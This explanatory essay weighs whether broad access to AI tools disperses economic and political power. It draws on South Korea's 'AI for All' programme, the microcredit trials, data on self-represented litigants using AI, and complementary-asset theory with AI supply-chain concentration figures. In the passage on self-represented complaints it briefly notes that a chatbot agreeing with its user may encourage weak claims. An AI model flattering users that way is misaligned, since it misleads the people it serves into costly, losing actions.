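# Would broad access to AI tools counter the concentration of power?

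## What broad access and power concentration mean, and why credit is a useful comparison

Broad access to artificial intelligence (AI) means that most people and firms can use capable AI at little or no cost, through a service or by running a model on their own machines. Power concentration means that a few people, firms or governments hold a growing share of economic or political control. OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, and Meta, which owns Facebook and WhatsApp, argue that the spread of AI tools will prevent power concentration. Governments have begun to pay for access on a large scale.

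South Korea is the largest case so far. On 15 December 2026 it launches "AI for All", a set of free chatbots and agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user). Three consortia led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao are developing the services on domestic models, according to Telecompaper's *Korea to launch govt-backed AI for All services on 15 December*. The chatbot will help people with government business such as taxes (AsiaOne, *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says*, 2026). The programme runs through 2030, Stan (2026) reported in *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access*. Two days later, Nam (2026) raised doubts about the cost of unlimited free use in *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions*, because nobody yet knew how efficient the models would be or what the state would pay for tokens, the units of text that providers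 use to measure AI usage.

If access is enough to keep power dispersed, a programme like this one is most of the policy a government needs. Otherwise, it provides a useful service but leaves the distribution of power roughly unchanged.

### Forms of access and who can withdraw them

Companies often describe broad access as the "democratisation" of AI. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, identify four meanings of the term: wider use of AI, wider participation in developing it, wider sharing of its profits, and wider control over decisions about it. They warn that these goals sometimes conflict, and they warn against equating democratisation with accessibility. Access by itself lets people use AI and, in some forms, gives them a limited ability to develop it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepts part of this in *Our principles* (2026), where he asks for democratic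 decisions about AI in addition to access.

Access also takes several legal and technical forms, and the difference that matters most for the distribution of power is who can take the access away.

The provider of a free product chooses which model free users get, how much they may use it in a day, and whether the service continues. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Meta promises free versions for billions of people, with an auction for those who want to pay for more compute, the computing capacity on which the models run. A free offer of this kind does not oblige a company to keep providing it.

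A paying customer has a contract, which may cover a subscription, a metered service or a quota of compute, and it binds the provider for as long as it lasts. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access for California's public servants*, of 4 December 2026, describes terms under which eligible state and local agencies pay no monthly platform fee and half the usual price for usage. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* describes a similar multi-year agreement for federal agencies, under which the company waives a licence fee of $15 per user per month. Usage still costs money in both deals, so an agency with a larger budget can use more AI. When the agreements run out, the parties have to negotiate again, and by then the agencies may have built their work around the product.

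Free and paid services usually offer "structured access", which means people can use a model but do not learn enough about it to build a modified version. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation*, a 2024 paper, adopts a comparison to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, calls the arrangement a lease, in which users get access and the owner keeps control.

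A developer cannot take back a model once it has published the weights, which are the trained model's numerical parameters. Anyone with enough hardware can run and modify a copy. However, the developer can decline to publish its next model, and users without the hardware have to rent it from a cloud company, which can raise its prices or close their accounts. Rehak doubts that open models alter much, because people who can run a mid-sized model still lack the data, labour and capital to create one. That objection concerns control over future models. Users with a copy on their own machines can keep using it, a security that no subscriber has.

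Finally, a state can guarantee access by law or pay for it. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of policy, proposes a legal guarantee in *To get AI right, it should be a right*. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the intelligence age* lists a planned research project to develop a practical framework for a "Right to AI". A legislature would have to vote publicly to repeal such a right, whereas a subsidy can lapse when its budget does, and South Korea's programme already has an end date.

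### Absolute gains and relative shifts

Economic power is the easier kind to measure. Statisticians can calculate the share of income or assets held by the richest tenth of households, or the share of sales that goes to the largest firms in a market. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a common measure of market concentration, is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of a hundred equal firms scores 100.

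Bargaining position is harder to observe because it depends on what each side can do if the talks fail. A farm labourer who can borrow enough for a month's food can refuse a low wage at harvest, and so has more power before any change appears in income statistics. Political power is influence over rules: who holds office, who gets a hearing from regulators, and whose preferences the law reflects when groups disagree. Researchers can count seats, donations and lobbying budgets, but these are rough proxies.

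An absolute gain makes someone better off than before, while a relative shift changes their share or bargaining position compared with others. Suppose two traders in a market earn 10 and 90, and both start using the same AI tool. The table shows three possible results, with the index applied to earnings.

| | Small trader | Large trader | Small trader's share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 10 | 90 | 10% | 8,200 |
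| Both double their income | 20 | 180 | 10% | 8,200 |
| Each gains 10 | 20 | 100 | 16.7% | 7,222 |
| Small gains 20%, large gains 50% | 12 | 135 | 8.2% | 8,501 |

The small trader is better off in every case, so a survey of user satisfaction would show no difference between the cases. But the concentration of earnings stays the same when both businesses double their earnings, falls when each gains 10, and rises when the tool works better for the larger business. Even when both double and their shares stay the same, the gap between their earnings grows from 80 to 160, which matters if they are bidding for the same shop or paying lawyers to fight each other in court.

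The companies' claim is at least partly about shifts in relative power. When Meta asks readers to imagine that everyone has a superintelligent lawyer, the benefit comes from removing one side's advantage over the other.

Broad access to AI also affects how income is divided between users and providers. In a hypothetical market, a hundred shops each take in 100. An AI service raises that to 120, and its only provider charges each shop 15. Every shop now keeps 105, so each is better off and the shops remain equal to one another. The provider, which previously earned nothing in this market, collects 1,500 of the total 12,000, or 12.5 percent, and can raise the fee next year. The Decoder noted in *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* that Altman offers access for end users as the alternative to concentration but doesn't mention competing providers, which lets OpenAI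 remain a central provider while presenting itself as a force for decentralisation.

### The promise of microcredit

AI companies tend to compare their product with electricity. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) begins with power lines arriving in a rural American town in the 1920s. Credit for the poor is a closer match in one respect, because its supporters also expected poor people to gain more control over their lives from a resource that the well-off already had. The effects of credit are also easier to test, because economists in several countries have assigned loans and bank accounts by lottery, which they can seldom do with power lines.

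Microcredit is the practice of making small loans to poor borrowers, usually for a small business. Its best-known pioneer is Muhammad Yunus, who taught economics at Chittagong University in Bangladesh. According to Times Higher Education's *Lending a helping hand*, Yunus thought it a serious injustice that the poor could not get affordable credit, and he began lending his own money in 1976. This grew into Grameen Bank, which lent to people without collateral, meaning property that a bank could seize if they failed to repay.

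In February 1997, more than 2,900 delegates from 137 countries met in Washington for the first Microcredit Summit, according to the organisers' own history, RESULTS's *Microcredit Summit Campaign*. They aimed to provide 100 million of the world's poorest families, especially the women in them, with credit for self-employment and other financial services by 2005. The draft declaration called microcredit a powerful tool against poverty and "economic dependence". Dependence involves power as well as income, since a family that can borrow from only one moneylender has to accept that lender's terms.

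Official bodies adopted the promise before there was much rigorous evidence for it. In December 1998 the UN General Assembly declared in a resolution, *International Year of Microcredit, 2005* (1999), that microcredit had lifted people out of poverty in many countries and had empowered women. The Norwegian Nobel Committee (2006) divided that year's Peace Prize equally between Yunus and Grameen Bank. It wrote that development from below "serves to advance democracy and human rights", but that microcredit alone could not eliminate poverty. In the same year, the Summit campaign set itself the larger goals of providing credit and other services to 175 million poor families and lifting 100 million families out of extreme poverty. Looking back on 2016, RESULTS conceded that microfinance had "not yet had the full impact on poverty" that it believed possible.

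By then the aim had widened from loans to financial inclusion, which also covers accounts, payments and insurance for people banks had not served. Access has clearly grown. The share of adults with an account rose from 51 percent in 2011 to about 79 percent in the latest Global Findex, the World Bank's survey of financial services, according to the Center for Financial Inclusion. In low- and middle-income countries, the share among women rose from 37 to 73 percent, according to the World Bank's *Mobile-Phone Technology Powers Saving Surge in Developing Economies* (2025), although 1.3 billion adults worldwide still have no account.

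Far fewer people borrow from a formal lender than have an account. *The Global Findex Database 2025* (2025) reports that only about a quarter of adults in low- and middle-income countries used formal credit in the past year. Another 35 percent relied on informal sources such as family and friends. Among the self-employed, 15 percent borrowed for business, most of them only informally. So almost everyone in a country can have an account while few small traders finance their business through a bank. Similarly, counts of people who have opened a chatbot may overstate how many use one for substantial work.

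### How to read a trial of access

People who choose to borrow differ from people who do not. They may be more ambitious or have a better business to begin with, and simply comparing the two groups would attribute the effects of these advantages to the loan. In a randomised trial, researchers use a lottery to decide which people or villages to offer loans. The groups are then alike on average at the start, so any later difference larger than chance would produce comes from the offer.

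Researchers can offer a loan but cannot make anyone take it. The share of people who use what they are offered is the take-up. The intent-to-treat effect is the average effect of the offer over everyone who received it, users and non-users alike. If the offer affects only those who borrow because of it, then:

intent-to-treat effect = rise in the share who borrow × average gain per new borrower

Suppose that 5 percent of households borrow in villages without the offer and 15 percent in villages with it, so the offer raises borrowing by 10 percentage points. If each new borrower gains 100, the average gain over all households is 0.10 × 100 = 10. A reader might underestimate the loan's value to new borrowers from the 10 alone, or overestimate the programme's effect on the village from the 100 alone. Dividing 10 by 0.10 gives back the gain per new borrower, but it doesn't measure the gain to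 the 5 percent who would have borrowed anyway.

Low take-up also makes effects harder to detect. If take-up is a fifth as high, the average effect is a fifth as large, and researchers need about twenty-five times as many households to distinguish it from chance. A statistically insignificant result may therefore mean that the loans did little, or that too few people took them for researchers to detect an effect.

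The same arithmetic applies to AI. If an employer runs a trial that gives half its staff a paid licence while the other half can use a free chatbot, 90 percent of the first group and 70 percent of the second might use AI. The trial would then measure what the licence adds for a fifth of the staff, which could be little even if AI is very useful.

An average gain of 10 per household can also hide very different outcomes. In a village of 100 households with ten new borrowers, all ten might gain 100, or one might gain 1,000 and the other nine nothing. These outcomes have opposite implications for the concentration of power, and only data on the households with the highest profits (the upper tail) can distinguish them.

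Gains may also come at a neighbour's expense. If the ten borrowers earn an extra 1,000 between them but take 600 of it from other traders in the village, the village gains only 400, or 4 per household. Dividing by 0.10 now gives 40, which is less than the 100 each borrower gained and leaves out their competitors' losses. If the losing traders live in the comparison villages, the programme looks better than it is. Because of these market-wide effects, some researchers randomise whole villages or regions and survey people who never borrowed.

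### The gap between the trials and the claim about power

The trials of financial access mostly measured profits, income, consumption and influence over household decisions, such as whether a wife helps decide how money is spent. They hardly ever measured changes in the concentration of power, such as changes in the largest landowner's share of the land, the moneylender's hold over customers, or the composition of the local council. Most designs also could not have detected an effect on national politics, because it would reach both the villages that were offered financial access and those that were not.

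Any conclusion about AI and power therefore needs a further inference, which is safer when a credit trial finds little benefit than when it finds a large one. The argument for access depends on people with little turning the new resource into income, independence or influence. If a well-run trial finds that the offer of credit brought poor households almost no additional income, it weakens the case that access shifts economic power by raising what they earn. A large gain in income would be weaker evidence that access shifts power, because richer households may have gained more, as in the last row of the table, or the lender may have taken much of the benefit in interest.

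The largest omission from the microcredit trials is the lender's own position. The trials study how a lender's offer of credit affects its customers, whereas the dispute about AI is largely about the companies that offer the tools.

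## The case that broad access disperses power

OpenAI and Meta both present the future as a choice between two distributions of power. In Altman's version, either "a small handful of companies" controls superintelligence (AI more capable than the smartest humans) or people hold power "in a decentralized way". OpenAI aims for the second outcome by giving general AI to as many people as possible. Altman and Pachocki argue from history that concentrated power makes societies fragile, while shared power makes them more adaptable and free. Their plan includes giving everyone on Earth a "personal AGI", or artificial general intelligence, which is roughly a system that can do most intellectual work.

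Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, goes further in his August 2026 essay for the company. Altman and Pachocki list safety and public oversight alongside access, whereas Zuckerberg treats wide distribution as the foundation of safety. He argues that people want incompatible things, so no single AI could be benevolent to all of them. In his view, the best protection is many people with their own AI agents, who will "naturally compete and check each other".

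Both companies earn more when more people use AI, so they have a commercial interest in this argument. The argument also has support outside the industry. Frazier (2026) warns in *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems* of a country where justice, opportunity and self-government go to whoever has the largest AI budget. Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, wants Congress to guarantee every American a minimum amount of AI use.

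### Cheaper expertise and new firms

The economic argument is that AI lowers the cost of starting a business, so established firms face more competition. Suppose a founder needs $60,000 for legal work, accounts and software, and another $40,000 for premises and stock. She has $50,000 in savings, so she needs a bank or an investor. If AI cuts the $60,000 to $5,000, the total falls to $45,000 and she can start with her own money. Her firm then gives customers another place to buy and workers another place to work, which limits how much established firms can charge and how little they can pay.

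In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg writes that people are starting to carry out their ideas without raising money or building large teams. He expects small groups with AI agents to run companies "at significant scale". He also predicts that companies will be smaller and more numerous, and that overall employment will rise.

Established firms can use AI too, so the argument needs a reason why newcomers would gain more. The best reason is that AI provides things established firms already have. A company with a legal department saves some money, while a new founder gets legal help she would otherwise have gone without. Zuckerberg makes a similar point about tutoring, which now goes mainly to children whose parents can pay for it.

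The argument is stronger if AI keeps getting cheaper, and Altman wants to cut the cost of AI infrastructure sharply. As an illustration, if the cost of a given level of performance fell 13-fold a year, work that costs $169 today would cost $13 in a year and $1 in two.

At that rate, a firm with a hundredth of a rival's AI budget could afford the rival's present capability in less than two years. But the calculation holds performance fixed, and by then the rival will probably have bought something better. Large firms can spend what they save on stronger models or more agents. Frazier reports that providers have been raising the price of tokens and that the biggest companies are still willing to pay millions of dollars for them. So the cost of a given task can fall sharply while the gap in total AI spending grows.

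### Checks on firms and governments

Many people have rights that take too much time or money to enforce. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 1,000 claims of $400 each. Appealing would take a customer a whole day or require a lawyer who charges more than the claim is worth, so only 50 people appeal. Even if all 50 win, the insurer keeps $380,000. If AI agents write the appeals and 600 people appeal and win, the insurer keeps $160,000, so wrongful refusals become less profitable without any change in the law.

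Frazier makes the point with a fictional character, Maria, who owns a taqueria in Laredo, Texas. Her landlord's lawyer used AI to draft an eviction notice, her insurer used it to deny her claim, and her largest competitor used it to undercut her prices. Maria has a free chatbot that cuts her off after five exchanges. Frazier thinks the difference between her AI and theirs could decide whether she stays open. Zuckerberg expects people with capable agents to check governments as well as businesses.

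For an agent's complaint to work, a court, regulator or ombudsman has to be obliged to hear it. A petition to an official who is free to ignore it changes little. The agent also has to be loyal to its user. Meta promises agents that share a person's goals instead of the company's, and a private mode in which even Meta cannot see the user's information. Users would need a way to verify these promises, above all in a dispute with Meta.

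People would also need to be able to leave a provider. The Decoder notes that Altman says nothing about competing providers, but his colleague Lehane includes choice in the "Right to AI". He wants people to be able to switch services easily and take their data and preferences with them, and he opposes large platforms that favour their own AI products. Easy switching would reduce a provider's power to raise prices or worsen terms once customers depend on it, which access alone would not do.

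### Wider use as a defence

Zuckerberg applies the same reasoning to computer security. Writing for Meta, he argues that one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, the systems' owners could find and fix the flaws. He considers open-source software more secure because more people can look for its weaknesses. He also cites the use of open models to patch vulnerabilities after security incidents such as the one at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

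Broad access would give attackers the same AI tools as everyone else. Zuckerberg answers that defenders will have more compute and sometimes better models, much as police forces and armies have more weapons than criminals. He proposes that AI companies give the government partly trained versions of new models, so that engineers can secure critical systems before the public gets access. This is sensible security policy, but it conflicts with his argument that citizens can use their agents to hold the government in check, because it makes public safety depend on the government having stronger AI than they do.

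OpenAI's leaders rely less on wide use alone. Altman wants to use AI quickly to secure open-source software and infrastructure, but he expects some models may make it easier to create a new pathogen, which would require defences across society. Altman and Pachocki compare the task with making cars safe, which took seatbelts, driving licences, traffic laws and crash tests. These measures came from legislators and regulators as well as drivers and manufacturers.

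### A superintelligent lawyer for everyone

Zuckerberg's best-known example is about the courts. In a piece for Meta, he writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage even when wrong on the merits. If everyone had one, he argues, justice would be fairer and more efficient than it is today, when the two sides often have unequal skills and resources.

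A simple formula that economists use for contests can test this:

chance of winning = own effort / total effort

Effort here means everything a side puts into the case, such as research, drafting and preparation. Suppose a tenant's effort is 1 and the landlord's is 9, so the tenant has a 10 percent chance of winning. The table shows what happens when both sides get AI. One could object that the formula has no term for who is right, so the last column gives the tenant's effort triple weight, as if the tenant's case were three times as strong.

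| What AI adds | Tenant's effort | Landlord's effort | Tenant's chance | Chance with a case three times as strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 9 | 10% | 25% |
| 10 to each side | 11 | 19 | 36.7% | 63.5% |
| Ten times what each side already had | 11 | 99 | 10% | 25% |
| 2 to the tenant, 50 to the landlord | 3 | 59 | 4.8% | 13.2% |

Adding 10 to each side's effort raises the tenant's chance to 11/30, or about 37 percent. As the amount added grows, the chance approaches one half, or three quarters for the tenant with the stronger case. This matches Zuckerberg's prediction that the original difference in resources stops mattering and the merits decide. But if AI multiplies each side's effort by eleven, the tenant's chance stays at 10 percent, because it depends only on the ratio between the two efforts. The tenant's chance improves only if AI increases the tenant's effort by a larger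 percentage than the landlord's.

There are reasons to expect something close to the second row. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) model the choice between hiring a lawyer and drafting one's own documents. They argue that the same improvement in AI helps a layperson more than a lawyer, because lawyers already produce adequate documents. The legal help that AI provides may also be good. Frazier cites a study by Julian Nyarko of Stanford in which law professors preferred AI answers to complex legal questions over fellow professors' answers 75 percent of the time.

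People who currently do nothing have the most to gain. A tenant who never answers an eviction notice has an effort of 0 and no chance of winning, and a tool that only multiplied that effort would leave it at 0. If a chatbot produces even a basic answer, with an effort of 1 against the landlord's 9, the tenant makes a tenth of the total effort and the chance of winning rises to 10 percent.

The cases in the lower rows of the table become more likely when the stronger side can buy more AI or get more out of it. Frazier notes that large law firms are developing their own models while people without lawyers are unsure whether and how they may use AI. He proposes a "token floor", under which the US Treasury would buy AI use in bulk and each person would get a monthly allowance to spend with any certified provider. Either a levy on the largest AI companies or the fund that already subsidises telephone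 and broadband service could pay for it. In the formula, the allowance adds the same amount to everyone. But it doesn't limit what a landlord can buy beyond it, so the tenant's chance could still fall if the landlord spent enough.

### What happened when people without lawyers used AI

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 gave Americans without lawyers a cheap way to draft legal documents. Shah and Levy studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases from before and after the release, excluding those brought by prisoners. For about two decades, at least one side represented itself in roughly 11 percent of cases, but that share reached 16.8 percent in the 2025 fiscal year. The increase came mostly in areas where drafting is a large part of the work, such as civil rights and consumer credit, and hardly at all in areas such as patents.

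Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved that AI caused the rise, since everyone got ChatGPT at once, leaving no comparison group. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers other explanations: household debt grew, and people who fall behind on debts get sued; and federal agencies that used to bring cases on behalf of the public pulled back in 2025. The debt explanation fits the figures poorly. Self-represented plaintiffs filed about 19,700 cases a year from 2015 to 2022 and 39,167 in 2025, while the number of cases with only a self-represented defendant fell from 4,650 to 3,896. If more people were being sued over debts they could not pay, the second number should have risen. The agencies' pullback is harder to rule out for 2025, but the increase had begun by 2024.

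More people are getting into court, and AI is probably part of the reason, but their results have changed much less. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, Shah and Levy found that judges dismissed about 60 percent before ChatGPT and 63 percent afterwards. Settlements rose from about 20 to 23 percent, outright losses fell from 19 to 13 percent, and outright wins stayed below 1 percent. Georgetown Law sees the changes in settlements and losses as a possible improvement that Shah and Levy underplay. Because the number of cases also grew, settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. Several hundred more people therefore benefit each quarter, though a settlement can be anything from a large payment to a nominal one.

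In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) scored 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs on sentence length, vocabulary and typical AI wording, and flagged those that looked most like AI text. Among complaints written without a court template, the flagged ones contained more legal citations, but judges dismissed 61.1 percent of them, compared with 53.6 percent of the others. Plaintiffs won 6.4 percent of the flagged cases that reached a clear judgment and 8.4 percent of the unflagged ones. Only 47 flagged cases reached a clear judgment, so the difference in win rates could easily be chance. Cohen-Sasson concludes that AI has widened access to drafting without a matching increase in access to remedies.

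The gap in dismissals is weak evidence that AI makes a given case worse. Easier drafting may bring in weaker claims that nobody would have filed before, and a chatbot that agrees with its user may encourage such claims. The share of flagged complaints also rose throughout the period, so flagged cases are more recent on average, and fewer of the slow ones have finished. Cases that end quickly are often dismissals, which would make the flagged group look worse than it is. Shah and Levy avoid much of this problem by following each case for 180 days.

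Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with a shift as large as the one from 10 to 37 percent. For AI to have helped that much while wins stayed below 1 percent, the new cases would have to be far weaker than the old ones.

Both sides also appear to be doing more. Shah and Levy counted the filings, orders and hearings on each case's docket over the first 180 days. The average rose from 16.9 to 23.3 entries, or 38 percent, in self-represented cases, and from 18.2 to 22.5, or 23 percent, in cases with lawyers. They warn of an arms race in which both sides write more and take up more of a judge's time without settling more disputes. These figures don't show which side gained an advantage, because they compare different cases and the self-represented count includes entries from the other side's lawyers and the judge. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising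 Legal Costs* quotes a self-represented litigant's opponent, who received replies to her filings within an hour. Some self-represented people have won with AI's help, but no database records how many.

AI seems to bring in new litigants, but it does not seem to have helped the poorest ones in particular. People who had not appeared in Cohen-Sasson's sample before filed 79.4 percent of the flagged complaints, compared with 70.2 percent of the unflagged ones. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who cannot afford the filing fee, fell from 42.3 to 35.9 percent after ChatGPT's release.

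Federal court records also miss most tenants like Frazier's, because eviction and debt cases mostly go through state courts, where the side being sued often has no lawyer. Stanford University (2026) estimates that state courts handle 20 million civil cases a year and that at least one party has no lawyer in about 75 percent of them. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI writing in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits in two California counties, excluding debt collection cases. Debt collectors may benefit from AI too. Georgetown Law points to evidence that companies use it to file debt cases in bulk and win when the debtor fails to respond. A Stanford team plans real-world trials of AI error checks, referrals to legal help and clearer court notices for people without lawyers. Those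 trials could show what AI does for individual litigants, which can't be determined from federal records.

### What the supporters concede

None of these writers thinks access is enough by itself. Altman calls for democratic decisions about AI, accepts that governments may need new economic models to share the gains, and can imagine periods when OpenAI gives up some empowerment for more resilience. Altman and Pachocki want an international organisation that could help slow the development of the most advanced AI when necessary. Frazier regards control by one provider as a danger in itself. He criticises Altman's earlier idea of giving every citizen a monthly share of a future OpenAI model, because one private company would control the supply.

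Zuckerberg concedes that a self-improving AI could come to outweigh everyone else combined, even with a fraction of the world's computing power. He also writes that nobody, including himself, should decide alone how superintelligence is deployed. Meta is therefore giving its independent board the power to approve the safety criteria for new models and to review whether each release meets them, though Zuckerberg acknowledges that he still controls the company.

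OpenAI's most important concession is that broad access need not include the most powerful models. Lehane writes that a right to AI "does not mean unmediated access to the most advanced frontier systems", and promises useful free tools instead. OpenAI repeated the point in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026), a policy paper whose ideas the company describes on its web page as "intentionally early and exploratory". Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, quotes the key passage: some systems may need controls for safety, but taking part in the AI economy "should not depend on access to the most powerful models". On this view, people need AI that is useful, affordable and private, and that gives them "real influence at work, in markets, and through democratic processes".

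A weaker model may well be enough for someone who wants to understand a medical bill or write a business plan. Influence over others is harder to gain with one, because it also depends on what the other side is using. Suppose a tenant's chance of winning a dispute with a landlord equals the tenant's share of their combined effort. If the tenant's effort is 1 and the landlord's is 9, the tenant has a 10 percent chance. If the tenant's free model then adds 10 and the landlord's frontier system adds 90, the chance is still 10 percent.

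## The case that power stays with those who own the complementary assets

Critics of the argument for broad access say that people can profit from a tool only by combining it with what economists call complementary assets, such as capital, skilled staff, data or customers. If everyone has AI tools but only a few own these assets, those few may take most of the gain. The idea goes back to the economist David Teece, who asked in 1986 why firms that invent something valuable so often lose the profits to others.

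Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of the 1986 paper, begins with the CAT scanner, which the British company EMI developed and brought to the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed training and servicing for such a complex machine, and EMI was not equipped to provide them. General Electric and Technicare already sold and serviced medical equipment, and they could copy the scanner's essential features once it was on the market. EMI lost its lead within six years. In 1979, its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention, and another company had to rescue EMI. By the eighth year, EMI had left the scanner business.

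Teece explains such cases with two factors: how easily others can copy an innovation, and who holds the assets needed to sell it. Coca-Cola has kept the formula for its syrup secret, whereas anyone can use the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for finding the best use of limited resources. The assets needed to sell an innovation can be generic, such as a factory that can make any running shoe, or specialised. Mazda's rotary engine, for example, needed repair shops with equipment that was of little use without the engine.

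An inventor whose product is hard to copy can license it, or take time to build the missing assets. If the product is easy to copy, competitors enter and prices fall when the assets are generic, but when a few firms control specialised assets, those firms are in the best position to profit. Teece thinks a firm with a complete monopoly over such assets could conceivably take all the profit from someone else's invention.

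### How the theory applies to generative AI

*Old Moats for New Models*, by Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, applies Teece's theory to the companies that develop general-purpose AI models. These companies get little protection from patents, but they can keep their weights, training data and practical know-how secret. Azoulay and colleagues doubt that secrecy will last, mainly because of the leak of Meta's Llama model in 2023. About a week after Meta began accepting requests for access, someone posted the weights online. University researchers quickly built new models from them, including Alpaca and Vicuna. By the end of the year, 30 percent of the language models that start-ups and academic groups introduced were based on Llama, Alpaca or Vicuna.

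Customers still adopted the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google after the leak. Azoulay and colleagues therefore expect a few firms to dominate the supply of models even if the knowledge behind them spreads. They point to the market for synthetic insulin, which Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still lead more than two decades after their formulation patents expired.

On this view, newcomers will mostly build applications on other companies' models, much as app developers depend on Apple and Google. In MIT Sloan's *Openness, control, and competition in the generative AI marketplace*, Azoulay notes that the owners of the models would then decide which applications to allow and how much revenue the developers keep. A large company could publish its models for commercial reasons, as Google did with Android. But Android's open licence did not lead to many new smartphone operating systems,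 and Google later tightened its control over parts of the platform.

### The assets in turn

Azoulay and colleagues list six complementary assets: compute for training, the infrastructure for running models, safety procedures, performance benchmarks, private training data, and the data that users generate. A company also needs capital and skilled staff, which are not on the list, to acquire these assets.

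Compute is the most expensive complementary asset. Meta planned to have 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2024, worth about $10 billion at retail prices. Publishing a model's weights spares others the cost of training it but not the cost of running it, which can be higher. Azoulay and colleagues cite an informal estimate that running ChatGPT may have cost more each week than training GPT-4, the model behind it.

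Any developer can collect public text, but private data and copyrighted material may require a licence. If courts require licences, the richest developers will find it easiest to pay. Teece (2018) argued in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy* that because much of the software for deep learning, the technique behind today's models, was free, firms needed large quantities of good data and a distinct product to profit from it. In biology, by contrast, the data for predicting protein structures were mostly public and the compute was affordable, so an academic group released RoseTTAFold soon after Google DeepMind's AlphaFold.

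Companies with existing customers can put AI in front of them at little extra cost. Google can do this through its Chrome browser, Microsoft through Edge, and Meta through WhatsApp. Marciniak's *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that customers also become harder for rivals to win over once they have adapted their data, security procedures and staff training to one provider. For example, hundreds of applications faced costly migrations when OpenAI changed how outside software connected to GPT-3.5, according to Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026).

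Capital helps a company acquire all of these assets. Brookings cites a McKinsey estimate that companies could spend more than $5 trillion on AI data centres by 2030. Marciniak describes how the advantage builds as compute leads to better models, better models attract customers, and customers' payments finance more compute.

An AI company can hold on to its chips and customers more easily than its skilled staff. Much of the craft of training a model is not in textbooks, so experienced engineers are valuable. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) mentions rumours that Meta offered pay packages of $100 million to recruit them from rivals. But engineers who change jobs take their knowledge with them, which makes models easier to copy over time.

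### Whether an early lead lasts

Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor, deny that the leading developers' position is secure. They are responding to legal scholars such as Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, who argue that AI has features of a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. These scholars say the leader can afford training runs that no rival would risk matching, and that data from its larger user base further improve its models.

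Goldstein and Salib reply that the best model is expensive to train, but one nearly as good is cheap. They estimate that open-weight models trail the best models by about six months. OpenAI spent more than $100 million to train GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a better model, V3, for just over $5 million. Neither figure includes research costs, but other developers can now use DeepSeek's published methods.

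The research group Epoch AI estimates that training costs halve every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $12.5 million in two years. Capability also rises slowly as compute increases, so a rival with far less compute may be only slightly behind.

In their view, user data matters less than it used to. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. Good problems are the scarce input, and engineers can design them without a large user base.

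Recent history supports the view that new developers can enter the market. In 2017 Google had money, data centres and the newly invented transformer, the design behind modern language models, yet OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. Investors have backed the newcomers on a huge scale. OpenAI's $110 billion funding round of February 2026 drew money from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. Amazon and Nvidia sell compute, so the round also shows how much new developers rely on the owners of complementary assets.

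Goldstein and Salib conclude that AI is not a monopoly and probably will not become one, and that even if it did, the best response might be to do nothing for now. This conclusion covers only general-purpose models, not chips and cloud computing, which they consider substantially more concentrated. They also accept that competition among model developers does not guarantee gains for ordinary people, because a dominant company elsewhere in the supply chain could capture the surplus.

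That reservation fits Teece's theory closely. If rivals can match a model within months, models are easy to copy, and the profits should go to whoever controls the scarce assets needed to use them. Fast imitation is therefore a reason to expect power to stay with the owners of chips, cloud services and customer relationships rather than with today's model developers.

The economist Joshua Gans agrees that complementary assets matter but doubts that anyone can yet identify the decisive ones. He recalls that in the 1990s he and many others expected the telephone companies to win the internet economy because they owned the lines into people's homes, and regulators worked to open up those lines. The main winner was Google, which did not exist when the debate began and which solved the problem of finding anything online. Gans thinks a new company may do something similar in AI. This is a good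 reason to distrust predictions about which firms will dominate, but it offers little hope that power will be dispersed, since Gans considers it almost certain that some firm will dominate.

### How concentrated the AI industry is

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which runs up to 10,000 for a monopoly, gives a rough comparison of market concentration across the supply chain. US competition agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The index figures come from Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, and are as of July 2026. The figure for AI accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI, is a minimum because it is calculated from the largest firm's share alone.

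| Part of the supply chain | Share of the largest suppliers | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models on OpenRouter | 19% (largest firm) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (largest firm) | 4,174 |
| AI accelerators | about 86% (one firm) | at least 7,396 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |

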